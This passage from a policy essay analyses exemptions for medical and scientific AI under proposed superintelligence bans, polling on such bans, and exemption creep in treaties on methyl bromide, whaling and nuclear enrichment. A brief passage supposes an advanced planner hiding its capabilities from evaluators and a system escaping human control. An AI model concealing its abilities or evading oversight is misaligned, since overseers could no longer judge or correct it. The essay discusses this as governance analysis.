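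6 × (6 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is five times the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. At the speed assumed in MIRI's proposal, 2,000 H100 chips would finish a run this size in about 30 days.

A categorical exemption might cover any model trained only on biological sequences. A laboratory developing such a model could start immediately and would keep a record of its data for inspectors. Its model would almost certainly not be a step towards superintelligence, so the exemption would work as intended. But a less careful laboratory could train the same kind of model on every known human virus and qualify just as easily. The first laboratory would also lose its exemption if it added doctors' notes to the training data so that the model could explain its predictions, even though that change is harmless.

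Under MIRI's later agreement, the laboratory would first need a carve-out. The Director-General would have to consider the activity safe, and neither Washington nor Beijing could object. Then the laboratory would hand over its code and data, and an inspector from each country would have to sign. That makes five points at which somebody could stop the project. If each had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance of getting through all five would be

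0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The real chance is probably higher, because a government that accepted the exemption would usually tell its inspector to sign. But a few months of negotiation could easily outlast the training.

The whitelist of approved techniques could also cause problems. Evo 2 isn't a standard transformer, because its developers wanted a design that handles very long sequences efficiently. If the whitelist didn't include that design, the agency would have to add it to allow one medical project, and developers of language models could then use it in their own monitored runs.

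One large advantage of the licence is that reviewers could notice the virus data and approve the model only if the laboratory removes the data or controls who uses the model.

| Regime | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models trained only on biological sequences | A record of the data | Nothing |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | A carve-out with two-thirds of the council | Oversight under the carve-out |
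| Later MIRI agreement | A carve-out without a veto, then two inspectors' signatures | Oversight under the carve-out |
| S. 5493 | Nothing, because the run is below 10^25 operations | Nothing, but the model is illegal if it can uplift weapons design |
| Aguirre's tiers | Nothing, if only its intelligence is strong | Possibly a safety case |

Aguirre's tiers probably suit this model best. The laboratory could train it without waiting, and officials would review a finished model they could test. Reviewing after training carries some risk, because a thief could steal the weights before the review. If the laboratory wanted to publish the weights, the review would have to happen before publication and be right the first time.

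### Combining categories and licences

A regulator could exempt a category but keep the power to review individual systems. Developers would register a model that fit the category's definition and could proceed after 30 days unless the regulator asked for a full review. Approval by default is sensible because the definition would already exclude most of the dangerous systems, and outsiders could check the register, as in the EU.

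Calling in only a few systems for review would save a great deal of work. The RAND index, for example, rated 28 of its 1,131 biological tools red or amber. If a full review took two weeks, one expert would need more than 40 years to review all 1,131 tools, but only about a year to review the 28. The regulator would miss some dangerous tools this way, but a regulator with that 40-year backlog would also miss them, or approve them without proper review.

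An authority could instead begin with licences and turn repeated approvals into a category. After reviewing several driving models, it could publish the conditions they had met and permit later models that met the same ones. MIRI's carve-outs could work like this. The authority would have seen real systems before writing the category, but it would have to define the conditions by things it can record, such as the training data and the model's possible outputs. A condition such as "similar to an approved driving model" would be too loose, since a general robot controller is similar to a driving model in many ways.

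The choice between a category exemption and case-by-case licensing can also depend on the danger. Regulators can judge from its category whether a genome model might escape human control, but they have to examine the particular model to judge whether it might help somebody design a pathogen. A biosecurity agency could therefore license models separately for the second risk. Biologists would then deal with officials who understand viruses and don't have to settle disputes between the United States and China.

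Hybrids such as C2S-Scale wouldn't fit a category based on scientific data, so they would need licences, at least above a modest size. The licensing authority ought to have enough staff, a duty to explain refusals and a fixed deadline for decisions, because a small laboratory can't afford to keep its engineers and chips idle for a year while it waits.

Blackburn's draft has a rough version of this mixture. It exempts narrow chatbots by definition, and its table of contents lists a mandatory evaluation programme for advanced AI. But evaluating the most capable general systems helps only if the tests can reveal the danger. If reviewers can't tell a safe planner from one that is hiding what it can do, q in the formula is close to zero, and a licence would give official approval to the developer's guess. A ban therefore needs a limit for the most capable general systems that the licensing authority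 cannot waive.

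## Do exemptions win support for a ban?

Exemptions make a ban harder to write and enforce, but many campaigners seem to think they make it easier to pass. If medical and scientific AI stays legal, people who hope that AI will help cure cancer can support a ban on superintelligence without giving up that hope. This reasoning is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence that exemptions win support.

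### How campaigners use the promise

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, has used this argument for years. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) describes a talk in which Tegmark asked people to raise their hands if they wanted AI to help cure diseases, and remarked, "That is a lot of hands." He then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it. The contrast is effective rhetoric, but hardly anyone would choose the second option. People who want superintelligence expect it to cure diseases too, so for them the choice is between faster cures with more danger and slower cures with less danger.

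According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark sorts systems by the same three properties as Aguirre and would keep controllable tools that have one or two of them, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars. In a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he argued that safety standards like those for medicines would let companies "focus on curing cancer and other things".

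Several people who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* make the same distinction. Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who wants specific tools for medicine and national security. The distinction evidently helps people with quite different politics support a ban without sounding hostile to technology, but that doesn't mean any of them would have refused to sign without it.

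Casar made the remark about medical breakthroughs on 23 September, the day the bill was unveiled. Three weeks earlier, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had introduced the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

Some campaigners argue for a ban without promising medical benefits from exempted AI. Miotti argues that superintelligence could cause extinction and that monitoring chips is practical. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes much the same approach in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, adding that superintelligence would threaten Britain's sovereignty. Both treat superintelligence mainly as a security threat, and discussing medicine might have distracted from that.

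Another reply to the medical objection is that superintelligence wouldn't cure cancer anyway. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026). According to the interview's introduction, the point matters politically because if superintelligence really could cure cancer, anyone who wanted to slow it down would essentially be letting people die. Javorsky's argument also supports the promise of exemptions, which reassures people only if they think the permitted tools can produce the cures they hope for.

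### What people want to keep

Medicine is a good choice for such a promise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adult citizens from June and July 2026. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected AI to do good than harm (57% to 16%). For jobs, the share expecting harm was 46 percentage points larger than the share expecting good.

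The promise offers less to people who like the AI they already use. In the same survey, 34% of respondents had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Only 29% of these heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it. Heavy users are therefore probably harder to persuade to support a ban, and an exemption for existing chatbots would matter more to most of them than one for protein models.

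An exemption for narrow AI also does nothing about a more common fear, that people will use AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, says they are "much more worried" about people using it to harm others. Someone with that worry might be less supportive of an exemption after learning that it covered tools that could help design a pathogen.

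### Do the polls separate tools from superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute released the best-known poll on superintelligence in October 2025. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

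*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. For expert-level AI, the figure was 57%.

Neither description fits a tool. The examples of expert-level AI include matching specialist doctors at treating patients and running research projects without human guidance. The 83% of respondents who called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI were therefore endorsing a reason to build the general, autonomous systems that campaigners want to restrict. Their answers show how much people want cures, but not whether narrow medical AI would satisfy them.

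The two results suggest that many people want the benefits and still favour restraint. Since 83% and 57% add up to 140%, at least 40% of respondents gave both answers. Among the quarter or so who knew most about what AI can already do, the figures were 91% and 71%, so the overlap was at least 62%. These people favoured restraint without being promised an exemption. Such a promise could add support only from the others, and the survey doesn't show how many of them withheld it because of medicine.

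Hardin reports that Tegmark summarised the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is true only in the narrow sense that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Including them, 16% were content for companies to develop superhuman AI, either at that pace or through normal business processes, and another 16% were ambivalent.

Newer polls asked more directly about opposition or a ban:

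- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a September 2026 survey by Bryson Gillette. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.
- Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked about the Sanders and Casar proposal in the week after its announcement, according to Common Dreams.
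- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that made people choose between policies. Its margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Poll | Sample | Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Not reported |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
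| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban, against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Temporary ban, against mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

The Data for Progress poll suggests that a ban can be popular without a promised exemption. In it, 63% of Republicans supported the proposal. The poll came out before Casar's remark about medical breakthroughs, and Common Dreams mentions no exemption in its account of the question.

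The ban was the same in the last two rows, but support fell by 42 points when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. As worded in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. The safety measures would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.

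An exemption might win over some of the 66%. The ban in the question covered every system more powerful than today's, including medical ones, so a voter who wanted better cancer detection had a reason to prefer guardrails. But voters might also have preferred guardrails because they thought guardrails would be enough, or that bans are bad for business, and the results don't show how many voters had each reason.

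Support depends a lot on how the question is asked. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which sounds quite close to a temporary ban. That question offered no alternative or opposing argument, and people tend to agree with statements presented this way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is more consistent with the responses when people chose between a ban and guardrails than with the 68% support for the bill.

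### An experiment on exemptions

None of these surveys varied whether the ban exempted useful AI, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The closest design is a pair of questions about data centres in the AI Policy Institute survey. Support for a local ban on data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with guardrails. To measure the effect of exemptions, the pollsters would instead have to keep the alternative the same and vary what the ban exempts.

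Researchers could randomly give each respondent one of four descriptions of a ban on superintelligence:

1. the ban alone;
2. the ban, with a sentence promising that AI tools for medicine and science would stay legal;
3. the ban, with a longer passage on which systems are exempt and which need a licence;
4. the ban, with a neutral sentence as long as the promise, for example about which agency would enforce it.

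Everyone would then choose between the ban and mandatory guardrails. Comparing the second group with the fourth would show whether the promise itself wins support, because both groups read the same amount of text. Comparing the third group with the second would show whether the details reduce support. Respondents should then read an argument they would certainly hear from opponents in a real campaign, such as that a ban would delay cures, and choose again.

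The experiment would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true levels of support p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the promise raised support from 21% to 26%, that would be about 1,120 people per group, or roughly 4,500 in total. A rise of ten points would need only about 300 per group. That is well within the means of the organisations that already pay for polls on AI, and the result would be more useful to drafters than another headline figure on superintelligence.

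### Would clearer exemptions satisfy the critics?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank for science and technology policy, criticized the bill the day it was announced (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, warned that the ban would sacrifice much of AI's promise. The first benefit he listed was "medical breakthroughs", a phrase Casar also used 20 days later.

The announcement did not exempt any medical AI, so a clear exemption would answer part of the complaint. Protein models, AI that reads scans and most other medical AI could keep improving, and Castro could no longer suggest that the ban would stop them.

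But most of the statement would still apply. Castro wants "more capable AI systems" in general, partly to improve productivity and lower costs for families, and thinks many of the worst risks are speculative. An exemption wide enough to satisfy ITIF would have to cover general-purpose models as they become more capable, which would leave little of the ban in place.

Castro also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI and gain a decisive lead. Exemptions do almost nothing to address this concern, because it is about the general systems that the ban would stop. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. A treaty with inspections would address Castro's concern better than exemptions or Tegmark's answer.

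So ITIF objects to the ban itself. Exemptions could still help in the argument with ITIF, because undecided legislators will also hear the medical objection, which probably draws the most sympathy.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan advocacy group, is closer to the sponsors' position. According to Roll Call, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He doesn't mention medicine or the loss of useful tools in the quoted remarks.

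Other statements from the group suggest what it means by "measured". In August, its senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that AI developers lack clear legal obligations and that a federal framework would supply them. In an op-ed on 2 September, Steinhauser called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. The group seems to want binding rules at home and an agreement with China, and it might prefer both to a ban that one country adopts alone. An exemption for medical AI would do little to address that preference. Dropping the domestic pause, or making it depend on an agreement with China, might do more.

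Like the Alliance, most voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred rules to a ban. To win over people like Steinhauser, the sponsors probably have to explain why guardrails would fail, which is harder than making a promise about cancer research.

### Could exemptions cost support?

Exemptions could also reduce support for a ban. A ban on superintelligence can be explained in one sentence, but each exemption raises questions about who qualifies and who decides. People who distrust AI companies might see the exemptions as loopholes. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and some of them might want a stricter law than the one proposed.

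Mixed messages are another risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That may reassure a cautious scientist, but a voter who has heard Sanders call for a permanent ban could reasonably wonder whether he and Russell want the same thing.

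Campaigners can avoid much of this by keeping the slogan short and putting the exemptions in the bill, where doctors, scientists and legislators will look for them. This works only if the bill exempts what campaigners say it does. Opponents can easily answer any talk of medical breakthroughs by pointing to the precursor ban in Casar's own bill.

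## Do exemptions widen over time?

Exemption creep is the gradual widening of an exemption until it weakens the rule it belongs to. Some treaty exemptions have widened this way, but at least one narrowed until it covered almost nothing.

### How creep works

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Suppose a wider exemption would earn three AI companies $100 million each per year and cost 300 million citizens $2 each. The citizens would lose twice as much in total, but hardly any of them would write to a legislator over $2, while each company could afford a team of lobbyists. Widening an exemption to a superintelligence ban would instead expose citizens to a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, which is even harder to notice than a $2 loss.

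Vague wording in an exemption helps lobbyists because they can ask an official to interpret "medical technology" a little more broadly, which attracts less attention than asking a legislature to change the law. Officials also tend to compare each request with the last one they granted. If they raise a compute allowance by 10% a year, no single increase looks reckless, but after ten years the allowance is about 2.6 times the original.

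In AI, companies could also relabel a general system as a medical or scientific one. This would be harder to police than plain fraud because the label might be partly true. Hybrids like C2S-Scale, for example, are useful to biologists.

### Methyl bromide: an exemption that shrank

Farmers used to pump methyl bromide gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries, but the gas damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were "critical".

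The parties set the test in 1997, in Decision IX/6. A use is critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments that want new production must also show that users are keeping emissions down, existing stocks are insufficient, and work on substitutes is under way.

Terms like "economically feasible" leave plenty of room for argument, and at first the exemption looked like a case of creep. In 2004 the treaty limited American production and imports to 30% of their 1991 level. For 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete, the parties authorised American critical uses equal to 37% of that level, partly from stocks. Then the amounts fell every year:

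| Year | Authorised US critical uses (tonnes) | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

The approval procedure probably helped. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* describes how it worked. The government nominated uses, a technical committee reviewed them, and the treaty's parties decided. The parties were due to settle the amounts for 2010 in November 2008. The agency then wrote a new rule each year and invited public comment. Growers therefore had to keep making their case and plan well ahead.

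The approvals were also specific. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* gives the approved users and locations for each use, and the conditions that make methyl bromide necessary there. Ginger, golf courses, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios dropped off the list, and many users switched to alternatives. Some alternatives have serious drawbacks. For example, sulfuryl fluoride, which replaced methyl bromide in many flour mills, is a powerful greenhouse gas.

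A few uses have been hard to eliminate. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP reports* page still lists a review of critical-use nominations for 2026 among the tasks of the treaty's technical panel.

The same treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating logs before export. Countries don't need the other parties' approval for this, and the exemption never expires. Use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for over two decades. The looser procedure may not be the only reason it hasn't fallen, because some importing countries insist on methyl bromide and a foreign pest can do lasting damage. But strawberry growers would have had much less reason to look for substitutes under an exemption like this.

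### Scientific whaling: an exemption that a government gave itself

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number and conditions. The convention also requires the whalers to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling meat from a research hunt is legal.

This clause became much more important after the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan formally objected to the suspension but withdrew the objection under American pressure. It began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987. The planned annual catch of minke whales was about 300 at first, rose to about 400 in the 1990s, and reached about 850 in a second programme that began in 2005. Japan also planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year under the second programme,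 but it killed few fin whales and no humpbacks.

The commission's scientists could criticise the permits but not refuse them. To stop the second programme, Australia had to sue Japan at the International Court of Justice, and the case took almost four years. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not fall under Article VIII. It accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research, but found that its design and implementation were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Japan had not properly justified the number of whales or seriously considered non-lethal methods, and the programme had no end date. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on the data.

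The ruling narrowed the exemption but did not end it. Japan stopped killing whales for research in the Antarctic for one season, then started a new programme with an annual catch of 333 minke whales. It also withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources. In 2019 it left the convention, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

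Research whaling is the closest of the historical cases to relabelling in AI. A whale killed for research provides the same meat as one killed for profit, so whalers could continue most of their old activity and call it research.

### Peaceful nuclear technology: one exemption faded, another is still in dispute

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article V also promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas.

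The United States carried out 27 nuclear test explosions in its programme for peaceful uses such as digging canals, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 120. The same devices can serve as weapons, as India showed in 1974 when it tested one and called it peaceful. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not abusing Article V, but it had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

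No country ever obtained a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ordinary explosives and machinery could do most of the same jobs without radioactive contamination, so few people had a reason to defend the provision. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions, and in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it.

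Uranium enrichment has caused much more trouble. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 4% for reactor fuel or 90% for bombs. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor any percentage. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

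F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are their shares of uranium-235. The table gives the work needed to make one kilogram at 90%, assuming the waste contains 0.3% when the feed is natural uranium and 0.7% in the other rows.

| Starting material | Kilograms needed | Remaining work (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 | 193 |
| 4% | 27 | 50 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 16 |
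| 60% | 1.5 | 4 |

A country that makes reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to make bomb material. Iran kept its main enrichment plant secret until 2002 and then defended it as a peaceful right. A 2015 deal capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran reached 60% in 2021. By June 2025, international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

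Most countries never used the exemption this way. About 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, and most of those without weapons buy their fuel abroad. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty and North Korea built them after leaving it.

### What kept exemptions small

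| Exemption | Who approves | Expiry | Who has to make the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The treaty's parties | Usually one year | Users and their government | US use fell to zero |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each government | None | Nobody, internationally | Roughly constant |
| Scientific whaling | The whaling government | None | Objectors | Planned catch nearly tripled |
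| Enrichment | Each government, with inspections | None | Mostly inspectors and critics | A few countries exploited it |

Substitutes evidently matter, since they ended the demand for peaceful nuclear explosions and helped farmers give up methyl bromide, but substitutes alone were not enough. Japan could have studied many questions about whales without killing them, and Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia. Neither government had to accept the alternative, and each probably wanted something it would not provide. Decision IX/6, by contrast, made a feasible substitute a reason to refuse an exemption for methyl bromide.

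The burden of proof probably made the other features more effective. An expiry date does little if renewal is automatic, and outside experts do little if the applicant can ignore them. Silence or deadlock left methyl bromide applicants without the gas but allowed whaling to continue. A handful of exemptions is too few to determine how much each feature contributed, especially since the one that shrank had all of them.

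### MIRI's carve-outs and S. 5493

MIRI's later agreement provides strong outside review, because the United States and China can each veto a carve-out. Neither could issue a Japanese-style permit unless the other tolerated it. The veto protects much less when both governments want the same carve-out. If American and Chinese companies both lobbied for larger "medical" models, no other country would have a vote unless the two powers had added it to the council.

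The veto could also make a bad carve-out permanent. Article IV sets no expiry date, and the technical body would presumably decide whether to withdraw a carve-out, a decision either government could veto. A country whose companies profited from the carve-out could therefore keep it in place on its own. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It handles this better because it would apparently make ending a carve-out easier than creating one. It requires two-thirds of the council to create a carve-out but only a majority for most other decisions.

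The drafters already make the Director-General's urgent rule changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Making exemptions lapse after two years would be a small addition. In the later agreement, it would mean that a veto could end an exemption instead of preserving it.

MIRI's record on the burden of proof is mixed, because a carve-out can create a presumption of approval for runs that developers would otherwise have to justify. The research rules may be more vulnerable to widening. Article VIII divides restricted research into "Controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "Banned" work, and researchers and organisations can ask the agency to move the boundary. Most requests will presumably come from people who want to do more research, and each one may look harmless. Requiring the agency to publish a running list of every change would at least make the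 total visible.

Small models can replace large ones in much of medicine, but the carve-outs don't require an applicant to show that a smaller model would be inadequate. A test like the one in Decision IX/6 would fit well here.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) has no published exemption for narrow AI that could widen. Relabelling a system wouldn't help a company much, because calling it medical, for example, changes neither its training compute nor its abilities. The bill's approval process also puts the burden of proof on developers. According to Roll Call, Casar defended this approach by telling reporters that companies in other industries don't get to rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

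The bill is weaker on outside review. Its expert board would only advise the new department, much as the whaling commission's scientists could only comment on permits. Roll Call reports that President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An administration with that attitude could approve nearly everything. The department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements, which might eventually bring in foreign reviewers, but the domestic ban would take effect without them. Press accounts mention no expiry date for the charters that companies would need after the pause.

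The precursor ban is so broad that exemptions may be most likely to widen through selective enforcement. If prosecutors quietly left popular chatbots alone, those chatbots would in effect have an exemption without a definition, reviewers or a renewal date.

### Would a ban without exemptions last longer?

A defender of exemptions can reply that a ban without them would fail sooner, because people would break it or legislators would repeal it. The history of methyl bromide offers some support. American law originally required the country to stop producing and importing the gas by 2001, with no exemption for critical farm uses. In 1998, Congress moved the deadline to 2005 and allowed critical-use exemptions, and the looser law then achieved most of the original aim.

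The NPT, which now has 191 parties, supports the same reply. Many countries without nuclear weapons would probably not have agreed to forgo them if the treaty had also required them to give up nuclear power.

Whaling is a less encouraging example. The research exemption may have kept Japan in the convention for three decades, but Japan used it to kill thousands of whales and still left. Norway, which had objected to the suspension of commercial whaling, resumed hunting in 1993. An exemption can delay a country's departure, but that does little for the ban if the country continues the forbidden activity while it stays.

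None of these treaties was a total ban, so they can't show how long a total ban would last. They suggest starting with exemptions for uses that people would otherwise fight to keep, and making those exemptions expire unless the users can justify them again.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

That strategy relies on correcting mistakes later. If the parties approved too much methyl bromide one year, they could approve less the next, and growers who had used up their gas had to request more. But a model's weights still work after its licence expires, and no authority can recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Expiry dates would therefore work best if developers had to keep exempted models on monitored servers.

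A single mistake could also be enough. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and the NPT, which has worked fairly well by ordinary standards, would fail that test several times over. Suppose an authority approves 1,000 powerful systems, and each approval has an independent 0.1% chance of permitting one that nobody can control. The chance of at least one disaster is

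1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real one for a protein model is surely far lower. But with general systems, the authority would defeat the ban if it kept granting the same exemption, even if the exemption never widened.

Technical progress may also create pressure to widen AI exemptions. In mathematics, general AI models have been replacing specialised ones, so the users of a narrow exemption may have stronger reasons each year to ask for a wider one. Progress had the opposite effect with methyl bromide, because better fumigants made the chemical easier to give up every year.
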